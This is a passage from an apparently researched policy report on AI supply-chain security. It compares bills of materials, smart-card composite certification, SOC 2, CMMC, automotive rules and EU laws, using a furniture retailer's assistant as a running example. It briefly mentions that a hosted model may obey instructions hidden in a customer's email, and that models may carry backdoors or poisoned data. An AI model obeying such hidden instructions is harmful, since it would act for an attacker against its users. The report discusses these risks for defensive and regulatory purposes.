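Every required field was complete. These fields cover the file's basic structure and the model's identity, much of which a program can fill in automatically. The AI-specific fields, such as known limitations and safety risks, were often weak or empty. An assessor who only checked that a bill of materials was valid would therefore accept many that contained little information about the model. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it can fail to recognise a limitation that the publisher did describe.

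Component lists for ordinary software have existed for longer, but they also have problems. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, collected the lists that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. No list met all the US government's minimum requirements, because GitHub left out the supplier's name. GitHub usually gave versions for direct dependencies, but listed indirect ones only when it knew the version of the package that needed them.

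Bhuiyan and colleagues ran three other tools on the same projects and got different lists. GitHub and Microsoft's tool tended to find more components, while Syft and Trivy (which attackers used to reach LiteLLM) often left out exact versions. A list without exact versions is much less useful in an emergency. A company that knew only that it used LiteLLM could not tell whether it had the malicious version 1.82.7 or the untampered 1.82.6.

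Two tools can also agree and both be wrong. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) therefore checked tools against a reference set of Python projects whose components the researchers had identified separately. The tools were moderately accurate at finding packages and poor at naming suppliers and licences. The task is difficult partly because projects record their dependencies inconsistently. For example, developers install one image library as "opencv-python" but refer to it in their code as "cv2".

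These results fit earlier work. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes one comparison in which the output of six tools for Java projects differed widely, and another in which no tool was complete and accurate across different kinds of software. An assessor can start from an automatically generated component list, but has to compare at least a sample of it with the system.

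### Flagged models that stay in use

A complete list of components helps only if somebody acts on it. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects.

The 5,040 projects were not necessarily in danger. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face had made for software tests. Some of the programs that name a model in their code may no longer be in use, and a model that triggered a warning may not have harmed anyone.

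One more worrying case is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, although the scanner had warned that its file could run code on the user's machine when loaded. The model's name appeared in 449 projects, including Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Activepieces used it in a plug-in and distributed that code in ready-made container images, so a company could end up with a reference to the model without having chosen it. Other developers had made 24 fine-tuned versions, and only four of those had moved to a safer file format.

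Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects to see how developers loaded the flagged models. In the recurring patterns, they found no check of a model's origin and no step that would make the file safer. Some developers had explicitly allowed the model to run its own code. The method looks for common patterns, so it could have missed an unusual check, and the code would not show whether a company had vetted a model before developers used it. The files also come from open-source projects, and companies may handle models more carefully in their private code. Still, for this sample, the code is more direct evidence than a survey, which would rely on what developers remember and are willing to admit.

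### Components that many systems share

Poor records also make it hard to tell how many systems would fail together. In Cesarano and Monperrus's collection, 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code and most of the indirect dependencies belonged to software that every stage relies on, such as tools for packaging programs and monitoring servers. An attacker who compromised one of these tools could reach data collection, training and the finished service at once.

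Model downloads are concentrated too. Only about 3% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' collection had more than 100 downloads. Download counts are a crude measure, however, because one company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. They also leave out hosted models, where a single change can affect every customer. Cesarano and Monperrus mention an example from 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. An application that relied on this ability could have got worse without its developer changing anything.

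A few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the world's cloud computing, and Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors for AI. Choosing a competitor does not always remove a dependency. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes processors for both Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Plexal and GCSCC report that malware hit TSMC in 2018 through an outside IT supplier.

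Suppose the furniture retailer's integrator pays a second AI company for a backup model. If both companies rent servers in the same data centre, one power failure could stop both models. If both use the same vulnerable processor firmware, one attack could expose customers' data through either company. The integrator would see only two separate suppliers in its contracts, so it would have to ask each company where its model runs and on what hardware. Neither is likely to give a small customer a full answer.

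Concentration also helps certification, because a thorough assessment of one widely used component can benefit thousands of integrators, far more than an equally expensive assessment of a model with 50 downloads would. A scheme with limited money would do well to start with the most widely shared components, but to find them it would need better inventories than most companies now have.

### Breaches that involve another company

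Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from a period ending in November 2025. Third parties were involved in 48% of them. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives the figure from the previous edition as 30%, double the 15% of the year before. Verizon, a telecommunications company, sells security services and so has an interest in how serious the threat looks, but its yearly report draws on real cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers.

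The increase does not show that suppliers have become three times as dangerous, because Verizon's broad definition includes breaches through vulnerabilities in another company's software. Such vulnerabilities have become the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. The victim often shares the blame, as organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities that the US government lists as under attack. The mix of contributors and cases in Verizon's data also changes from year to year. Third parties were involved in 61% of breaches in manufacturing but 32% in healthcare. None of these figures is specific to AI.

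Verizon also reports that only 23% of third-party organisations had completely fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. This extra login step makes a stolen password less useful. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, resolving half of the problems took almost eight months. A supplier could truthfully say in a questionnaire that it requires multifactor authentication and still have accounts without it.

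Companies also use AI services that they never bought. According to Verizon, 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of users accessed AI services on those devices through non-company accounts. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the 45% as unapproved use, but the report's summary includes approved use as well. The 67% is more relevant to an assessor, because an inventory based on contracts and invoices would miss services that employees use through private accounts.

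## How existing schemes pass assurance between companies

Makers of bank cards, cloud software, military equipment and cars also depend on suppliers whose work they cannot fully examine. In each industry, one company can rely on another's security evidence, but the evidence differs. The laboratory testing a card receives the chip's test results, and a cloud customer receives an auditor's report. A defence contractor checks a subcontractor's certification status, and a carmaker and its supplier sign an agreement on who does which security work.

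### From a chip to a bank card

A smart card, such as a bank card or an electronic passport, contains a chip, an operating system and one or more applications, often from different companies. *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024), a page from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that the industry wanted to evaluate a chip once and use the result for many cards. This led to composite certification, which reuses a certified component's evaluation when certifying a larger product that contains it. The EU's EUCC scheme has adopted the method.

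The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), part of a shared rulebook of European certification bodies, describes the procedure in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip and tries to break it, and a certification body certifies it. The chip maker supplies guidance on how software must use the chip's protections.
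2. The chip's laboratory prepares a shorter version of its confidential evaluation report. This covers the attacks it considered, the tests it ran and how well the chip resisted. Everyone involved in the chip's evaluation has to approve the contents.
3. A card developer writes software for the chip, following the guidance, and a laboratory is hired to evaluate the finished card.
4. The developer asks the chip maker to release the shorter report. Once confidentiality agreements are in place, the chip maker or its laboratory sends the report directly to the card's laboratory.
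5. The card's laboratory checks that the card contains the certified version of the chip, that the security claims for chip and card don't conflict, and that the developer followed the guidance. It tests and attacks the complete card, but does not repeat the chip's functional tests.
6. A certification body reviews the results and certifies the card. Another company can then build on the card in the same way, for example by adding an application.

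The check on the guidance matters because software has to configure or switch on some of the chip's protections, and a careless developer can leave the card vulnerable even if the chip is secure.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), which applies to the newest edition of the Common Criteria, limits information sharing to a need-to-know basis.

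| Evidence about the chip | Card developer | Card's laboratory | Card's certification body | Company paying for the card's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed security claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidance for using the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared report on attacks and tests | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chips on which to run test software | No | On request | No | No |

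The card developer never sees how the laboratory attacked the chip, although its own product depends on the result. This addresses the objection that certification would expose suppliers' trade secrets, which go only to another laboratory and a certification body. Under the European Commission's EUCC regulation, the chip's laboratory and certification body must share the relevant information with the card's laboratory and certification body. The public learns only that the laboratory's report exists. For example, the sec-certs website lists the report for one Infineon chip as a confidential document.

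The Common Criteria also offer a way to combine two separately certified products by evaluating only how they interact. The Joint Interpretation Library describes this method as unsuitable for smart cards, because it cannot show resistance to more than fairly basic attacks. Banks and passport offices need protection against skilled attackers with good equipment, so the laboratory has to attack the finished card.

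### How long the evidence lasts

A shared report can be reused for at most 18 months. Within that time the card's laboratory must submit its own evaluation report, including the results of its attacks. In a longer chain, the Joint Interpretation Library counts the 18 months from the oldest shared report, so a new report on the operating system does not extend the deadline for an old report on the chip. If attack methods improve greatly before the deadline, the card's certification body can demand a reassessment of the chip. The chip also needs a valid certificate, normally at the card's assurance level or higher.

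The 18-month limit applies when the card is evaluated, and the card's certificate can last five years. When it expires, the evidence about the chip may be six and a half years old. Passports and identity cards are usually valid for about ten years, according to Eurosmart (2022), an industry association for digital security. Their makers therefore have to renew the product's certificate several times.

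Information about a flaw is also supposed to get back to the supplier. If a laboratory finds a weakness in the chip while evaluating a card, SOG-IS's template for the shared report, *ETR for composite evaluation* (2015), requires the laboratory to inform the chip's certification body. Under the EUCC, a certificate holder must monitor the product and its known dependencies for vulnerabilities. National authorities also check a sample of at least 4% of certificates every year.

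### ROCA and EUCLEAK

The German company Infineon makes chips for many of the world's smart cards, passports and security keys. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in the software library that Infineon's chips used to generate cryptographic keys. The flaw allowed attackers to work out private keys from the matching public keys, which anyone may see.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) traced the flaw through the public documents of Common Criteria certificates. Their software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to one of those 16. Some of the 119 products may not have used the faulty function, so each would need to be checked. A search of the official portal for the library's version number found only 32 certificates.

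Estonia, whose citizens use their identity cards to vote online, learned late that it was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider circulated a warning to EU governments that named two vulnerable card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not get the information it needed until early September, shortly before local elections.

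Even a complete search of certificates starting from the two products named in the warning would have missed Estonia's card. Janovsky and colleagues followed references from those products to their chips, and from the chips to more than a hundred other certificates. The Estonian card was not among them because it used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library, so finding it required knowing that the library was the shared component. An AI bill of materials that listed only a system's main model, and not the libraries used to run it, would leave the same gap.

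The second flaw went unnoticed for longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that the time Infineon's library took for one step in creating a digital signature varied slightly. Someone who holds the device for a few minutes can measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions and later calculate its secret key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites, and could then have made a working copy of the device.

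The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations of the chips and the library, at levels meant to test resistance to skilled attackers. If each evaluation had had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 0.02%. So the true chance of finding it was probably much lower, or the evaluations were not independent, and both explanations are plausible. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, and outsiders cannot repeat its confidential tests. If laboratories all follow the same list of known attacks, they can all miss an attack that isn't on it.

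The danger to ordinary users was small because the attack needs physical access, expensive equipment and expertise. Roche advised people to keep using their security keys, which still protect them from fake login pages. As far as he knew, all Infineon security chips running the library were vulnerable, but he had not tested whether the attack worked on passports or other products containing them. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's BSI had the flaw and had to be recertified with updated software.

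### What certificates reveal about each other

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) examined how often certified products depend on one another. They searched the documents of 5,394 Common Criteria certificates and found 2,712 references to other certificates. They then trained a classifier to separate references to a reused component from references to an earlier version of the same product. The classifier was wrong about 10% of the time, so the figures are approximate.

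Composite certification has a long record, but almost entirely in smart cards and related devices. About 62% of smart cards and their chips reused another certified component, compared with fewer than 3% of products outside that category. Operating systems contain far more code than cards but seldom rely on certified parts.

The ten most widely reused components were all chips, and 23% of the smart cards with valid certificates in November 2023 depended on them. The chip with the most dependents contained the library with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other products relied on that chip directly or indirectly. In 15 smaller groups of connected products, a serious flaw in the most reused component could expose about 70% of the group on average. In *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products*, Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with almost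 6,000 certificates and again found that about a dozen components supported at least a tenth of all certified products.

Janovsky and colleagues nevertheless argue that these references improve security, because independent laboratories have examined the components and the links make it possible to trace a flaw. Smart cards are easier to trace than the model families on Hugging Face, where publishers might not name a parent model.

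The record on time limits is mixed. In Dutch composite evaluations of smart cards, only 1% of the reused certificates were more than 18 months old. The share was 19% in France and 23% in Germany, although it was only 4% among French products certified since 2020. Some of the older chips may have passed an unpublished reassessment. The researchers also found 14 products that referred to a component whose certificate had already been archived when their own was issued. In one case, the certificates for eight versions of a German network connector referred to a smart card, and the latest was issued almost three years after the card's certificate had been archived.

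Some suppliers responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the scope of their certificate instead of fixing the product. Others set a narrow scope from the start. One company obtained a certificate for a network camera on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network. A buyer who saw only the certificate would have had no reason to suspect that the camera's network connection was probably untested. Such limits should become easier to check in the EU, because the European Commission's 2025 amendment requires ENISA to publish the detailed security claims behind each EUCC certificate.

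Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, described certificates as snapshots in a November 2026 interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. She explained that a product that "meets the criteria" meets only the claims its supplier chose, within the scope the supplier defined. A procurement manager can look up the version, the tested configuration and the exclusions, but the certificate doesn't show what researchers have discovered since or whether it is still active.

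Bakhtina cited her team's finding that about six in ten vulnerabilities matched to certified products became public after the certification date. The other four in ten were already public when the product received its certificate. Some of these products may have contained a fix, but this is often unclear from the public documents. The share of certified products with any matched vulnerability was much smaller. Janovsky and colleagues found at least one for only 88 of 1,631 active certificates, or about 5%. They left out smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public database they used, so the true share is probably higher.

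Stricter evaluation was associated with less severe vulnerabilities, but barely fewer of them. This does not prove that the stricter evaluation was the cause.

### Composite certification for AI models

ECSO, a European cybersecurity industry body, argued in 2022 that cloud systems and cars are now so complex that they can be certified only if they are assembled from certified components. AI systems are similarly complex, and the Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 rules in principle allow composite certification for any secure IT product. The furniture retailer's assistant could be the composite product, with the hosted language model in the role of the chip.

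The model's laboratory would then send the assistant's laboratory a confidential report on the attacks it had tried. The software firm would receive only guidance, such as a warning that the model may obey instructions hidden in a customer's email and that the mail tool needs a fixed list of recipients. The assistant's laboratory would check that the firm had followed the guidance and then attack the finished assistant. This would partly address the problem that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, because the laboratory would test the model together with its tools and data.

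A chip's circuits, however, stay the same after it leaves the factory, even if software misuses the chip, whereas a model can change. Fine-tuning alters the parameters that the first laboratory examined, and the provider of a hosted model can replace it without the integrator doing anything. Composite certification would therefore suit a fixed version of a model that the integrator uses unchanged. If the integrator adapts the model, the second laboratory would have to repeat much of the first one's work.

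Smart card laboratories also work from shared lists of attacks and a common method for rating their difficulty, developed over decades. EUCLEAK shows that such a list can be incomplete, but it still lets a second laboratory understand what the first meant by "resistant". No comparable agreement exists for backdoors or hidden instructions, so two laboratories could both report that a model had passed and mean different things by it.

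The number of components is another obstacle. A few chip makers supply most of the smart card industry, so one expensive evaluation can cover many products. According to Janovsky and colleagues, most Common Criteria evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 software packages behind 48 AI projects, and certifying them all at €100,000 each would cost more than a billion euros. Composite certification could be affordable for a few widely used models, but not for all the software around them.

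### Cloud services and SOC 2

SOC 2, the US framework behind LiteLLM's audit reports, suits services better than a product certificate does because its reports are not tied to one version. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which publishes the framework, allows two ways of handling a supplier whose controls the audited company relies on.

Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the supplier does, but the audit does not cover the supplier's controls. The report lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has. If the firm behind the retailer's assistant had such a report, the firm might assume that the cloud company restricts entry to its data centres. The auditor would not test this, but would look at how the firm supervises the cloud company, for instance whether anyone reads the cloud company's own SOC 2 report and follows up on the problems in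 it.

Under the inclusive method, the audit covers the supplier's relevant controls. The supplier has to describe its system, state in writing that the description is accurate, and let the auditor test its controls. A small supplier that depends on one large customer might agree to this. A cloud company with a million customers could not admit a separate auditor for each of them, so it commissions one audit and gives every customer the report.

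SOC 2 reports also list controls that are left to the customer. A provider may protect its login system well but rely on the customer to close the accounts of employees who leave. If the customer never reads that list, those accounts may stay open even though the provider's report is accurate.

To follow the whole chain, the retailer would have to obtain reports from the firm, the cloud company and any suppliers those reports leave out. It would then have to compare the assumptions in each report with the controls tested in the next. The reports may also cover different periods. Companies often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which the company itself, rather than an auditor, declares that nothing important has changed.

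It is hard to judge how well this works because SOC 2 has no public register and companies usually share their reports only under confidentiality agreements. Researchers therefore cannot trace references between reports the way the Masaryk team did for the Common Criteria. Outsiders also cannot easily count how many reports leave out an important supplier, or how often a supplier lacks the controls assumed in a customer's report.

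For AI, the most useful part of SOC 2 may be its division of controls between provider and customer. A model provider could state that it restricts access to the model's parameters and logs every version change, and that customers must limit what their agents can do. An auditor could test the provider's controls even if the model changed every week. However, SOC 2 sets general criteria and lets each company choose controls that meet them. It requires no test for backdoors or poisoned data.

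### US defence contractors and CMMC

The US Department of Defense applies its security requirements to any company that handles its sensitive information. Contracts have for years required contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified information, but for most of that time the department relied largely on contractors' own word that they were doing so. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, adds formal assessments. The department's cost estimates for the program are in its October 2024 rule.

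| Level | Information the company handles | Who assesses it | Estimated cost for a small company over one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The company, every year | About $6,000 |
| 2, self-assessment | Controlled unclassified information | The company, every three years | About $37,000 |
| 2, certification | Controlled unclassified information, for most such contracts | An independent assessment organisation, every three years | About $105,000 |

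A third level, for the most sensitive programmes, adds an assessment by the government itself. At Levels 2 and 3, a senior official must also confirm every year that the company still complies. A false statement can lead to heavy penalties under US fraud law.

The requirements reach subcontractors through flow-down. If a main contractor needs a Level 2 certificate and passes controlled information to a subcontractor, the subcontractor needs one too, and so does any company further down the chain that receives the information. The main contractor must check that the subcontractor has the certificate before awarding the work. It cannot look up another company's result in the department's database, so it has to ask the subcontractor for proof.

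The department is introducing CMMC in four phases. The first began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Under the published timetable, the second began on 10 November 2026, and the department now plans to require Level 2 certificates in suitable new contracts. Level 3 follows a year later, and CMMC is due to apply in full in November 2028.

The estimates in the table leave out the cost of the security measures, because the department reasons that contractors were already required to have them. A company that had neglected them will pay much more. Even $105,000 is a large sum for a workshop with 20 employees and one small defence contract, and some suppliers may prefer to leave the market.

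The department expected about 76,600 companies to need a Level 2 certificate eventually. Each would need an assessment every three years, which makes roughly 25,500 assessments a year. In autumn 2025 there were fewer than 100 authorised assessment organisations. Even 100 would each have to complete about 255 a year, or one every working day. The gradual introduction gives the industry time to train more assessors, but growing fast is risky. In January 2025 the inspector general found weaknesses in how the department ensured that assessment organisations met the requirements for authorisation.

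It is too early to tell whether CMMC reduces theft of defence information. Companies have only recently begun to need certificates, and the department does not disclose most of the breaches needed for a comparison.

Flow-down would work for some AI suppliers and miss others. If a contractor sends controlled information to a hosted language model, the cloud service has to meet the government's security requirements for such services. Flow-down does not reach the publisher of an open-weight model or the volunteers who maintain an open-source library, because they receive no information from the contractor. Yet a backdoor in that model or library could expose the information the contractor protects. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. Its flow-down depends on what information a supplier receives, so an AI scheme that copied it would also need a rule based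 on what a component can do inside the system.

Unlike AI certification, CMMC Level 2 rests on a published list of 110 requirements, such as limiting access to authorised users, and contractors had years to prepare for it. If CMMC still has trouble finding assessors, a scheme for AI would probably have more trouble, because its assessors would need rarer skills and would work to requirements that are still changing.

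### Carmakers and their suppliers

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, many of them made by suppliers that buy chips and software from further suppliers. UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and others apply, makes the carmaker responsible for managing the risks from all of them. An approval authority first examines how the carmaker manages cybersecurity and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then examines each type of vehicle. The carmaker must show that it has collected and verified the necessary information from its supply chain, but its suppliers do not receive their own certificates under the regulation.

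Many carmakers organise this work according to ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Before choosing a supplier, the carmaker asks for evidence that the supplier can develop and maintain a secure component. The two companies then sign a cybersecurity interface agreement.

Suppose a supplier makes the unit that connects a car to the mobile network. Its agreement with the carmaker names a contact person on each side and states who analyses the threats, who tests the unit, and which results the supplier must hand over. It also sets deadlines and an end date for security support. If somebody discovers a vulnerability, the companies must agree on who does what. The supplier must also tell the carmaker if its requirements are unclear or contradict each other. When the supplier buys a modem from another company, it becomes the customer and needs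 a similar agreement with that company.

Carmakers can also reuse assessments of a supplier's organisation. Under TISAX, a programme that began in the German car industry, an approved auditor examines how a supplier protects information, and the supplier decides which customers may see the result. A supplier with ten customers therefore avoids ten nearly identical audits. Like an ISO 27001 certificate, a TISAX assessment is evidence about the company rather than a particular component.

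Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics did not meet UN Regulation 155 and redesigning them was not worth the expense. The regulation can therefore keep a product off the market, but this does not show that approved cars are harder to attack. Interface agreements are private contracts, so outsiders cannot check how complete they are or whether the companies keep to them.

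The agreement's contents would transfer easily to AI. The firm building the retailer's assistant needs to know who tests a new version of the model, how much notice it will get before a change, who investigates a suspected backdoor and how long the provider will support the version it uses. A related rule, UN Regulation 156, requires carmakers to check, before releasing a software update, whether it affects a vehicle's approval. An AI scheme could require the same check for model updates, but the check would have to be quick, because a language model may be replaced within months, while a car model stays in production for years.

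A carmaker's bargaining power is harder to transfer. A carmaker that orders a million units can insist on test results and a named engineer. The software firm is one of many customers of a large AI company and will usually have to accept its standard terms. The firm could get a useful agreement only if the provider offered one to all its customers, or if a law or certification scheme required it.

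With a downloaded model, there may be nobody to sign an agreement with. ISO/SAE 21434 allows for parts that a supplier developed without a particular car in mind and for parts that a carmaker bought off the shelf. In the first case, the supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the carmaker confirms that they hold in the car. In the second, the carmaker has to decide whether the available documentation is good enough and make up for what is missing. Like the carmaker in the second case, the firm would have to test its small open-weight sorting model itself, restrict what the model can reach, or choose one with better documentation.

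## What laws and contracts require of suppliers and buyers

A small integrator can rarely get a large AI company to sign the kind of agreement that a carmaker gets from its suppliers, but EU law now requires some such agreements. The main laws are the AI Act; the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products containing software; and NIS2, a directive on the security of companies in important sectors.

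| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Protect the system, including against poisoned data and models | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Those providers and their suppliers | Agree in writing on information, access and help | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose AI models | Document the model for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
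| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Makers of products containing software | Check third-party components and report flaws to whoever makes them | 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The same makers | Report attacks to the authorities and inform users | 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors | Manage the risks from direct suppliers | October 2024, through national laws |

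The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's safety or rights. An assistant that answers questions about furniture deliveries is normally not high-risk. But the software firm might also sell the retailer a tool that ranks job applicants, built on the same hosted language model. That tool would be used for recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

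### High-risk systems and their suppliers

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The duty falls on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name. The software firm is therefore responsible for protecting its recruitment tool against a backdoor in the language model, even though another company trained the model. The word "appropriate" gives the firm some protection, since it can hardly be at fault for missing a backdoor that no practical test could find.

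Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this requirement to AI models. The firm could now ask the model maker for the results of its backdoor tests, or for a way to send the model unformatted prompts. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, although the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

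Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such an agreement, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The publisher of a small open-weight model that can only sort text would normally be exempt, but the publisher of an open-weight model that can write, translate and program would need an agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk system. A publisher with thousands of unknown users cannot negotiate with each of them, so it could at most attach standard terms to the download.

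Another part of Article 25 applies when a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The retailer would become the provider if it adapted its customer-service assistant to rank job applicants. The software firm would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow targeted access for testing. However, the firm owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, which it could do in one sentence of its terms of use.

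The July amendment also allows fines for breaches of these duties. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small firm with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000, and a large model maker with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. But the new clause mentions only "providers and operators", which the Act defines by their role in supplying or using AI. A company that sells labelled training data may be neither, so the fine may not apply to it even though the duty to make an agreement does.

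An independent body might not examine the recruitment tool, because under Article 43 providers themselves assess most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model would count as such a change.

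### Information about general-purpose models

Article 53 also helps the firm with its ordinary customer-service assistant, because it applies whether or not the finished system is high-risk. The maker of a general-purpose model must give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. This information must include at least the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The minimum contents do not include security test results, the names of the maker's own suppliers or advance notice of changes.

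A voluntary code of practice goes slightly further by having companies that sign it promise to answer integrators' additional questions, normally within 14 days, if the answers are necessary for understanding the model or complying with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, notes that following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, under which authorities would assume that it complies unless they find otherwise.

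Makers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty if they publish the parameters and basic information about the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Exempt makers must still publish a summary of the training data. The maker of an open-source model may therefore owe no documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement under Article 25 when somebody uses the model in a high-risk system.

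Companies and individuals who adapt a model seldom acquire duties of their own. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, they become the provider of a general-purpose model only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compression and most fine-tuning use far less. The publisher bartowski would therefore not have to document the compressed copy of Qwen, and neither would the makers of most adapted models on Hugging Face have to document theirs. Integrators who download such a model depend on whatever documentation its publisher chose to provide.

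### Standards and other evidence of compliance

The Act's requirements are broad, and detailed technical standards are supposed to make them workable. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, including the draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282.

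ETSI, another European standards body, has already published EN 304 223, which sets basic security requirements for AI and is based on a British government code of practice. Under this standard, a company that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and add protections. It must also repeat evaluations on released models it intends to use, and tell users before updating a model. These requirements suit an integrator well, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

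An EU cybersecurity certificate can also count as evidence. Under Article 42(2), a certified high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the certification scheme. The only EU scheme in operation, EUCC, was not designed for AI. If an EUCC certificate covered the recruitment tool's login and encryption but not its model, the firm would still need other evidence that it had dealt with data poisoning.

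The new Article 42(3) refers to a third route, through the Cyber Resilience Act. A product that meets that law's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the maker's declaration demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires. Makers therefore don't have to prove the same thing twice, but for many products the declaration is the maker's own statement, without an independent assessment.

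### Third-party components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that customers install, but generally not a service that runs only on the supplier's website. It probably wouldn't cover the retailer's online assistant, but it would cover a version that shops install on their own computers. For that version, Article 13(5) would require the firm to exercise due diligence on every third-party component, including free open-source software. According to the law's preamble, this can include checking whether a component receives regular security updates, searching databases for known vulnerabilities and running further tests.

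The firm must also keep a machine-readable list of components, covering at least the top-level dependencies. A list that included PyTorch but left out torchtriton, the indirect dependency that attackers imitated, could meet this minimum. The firm doesn't have to share the list unless an authority asks for it, so customers have no general right to see it.

Under Article 13(6), a firm that finds a vulnerability in a component it got from somebody else must report it to the people who make or maintain the component. If the firm has written a fix, it must share that too. This could help volunteer projects, which often get more complaints than fixes from the companies that use their work. The rule does not oblige the project to accept the fix or tell its other users about the vulnerability.

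Products normally need security support for at least five years. This is hard for a firm to promise if its assistant is built on a hosted model, because the model's maker may retire it much sooner. The firm would have to plan for switching models and test each replacement, or negotiate a longer commitment from the model maker.

The rules on reporting attacks already apply. A manufacturer that learns that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users, but the law sets no fixed number of hours for that. The October attack on LiteLLM fits the definition of a severe incident because it put malicious code into a product. Whether the company had to report it under this law depends on whether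 the compromised free version counts as commercial, which is less clear than for its paid version.

### NIS2 and the rules for banks

NIS2 applies to companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The cloud company behind the retailer's assistant would have to comply, but a furniture shop normally would not. Article 21 requires covered companies to take security measures in their relationships with direct suppliers and to consider how those suppliers develop their software. A covered company that bought LiteLLM's gateway would have to consider LiteLLM, but would not have to examine Trivy, the security scanner through which the March attackers got in. If it asked how LiteLLM built its releases, it might learn that the build pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version.

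A more detailed regulation from 2024 applies to cloud companies and some other digital businesses covered by NIS2. Where appropriate, their contracts with suppliers must include terms such as prompt notice of incidents, a right to audit or receive audit reports, and conditions for subcontractors.

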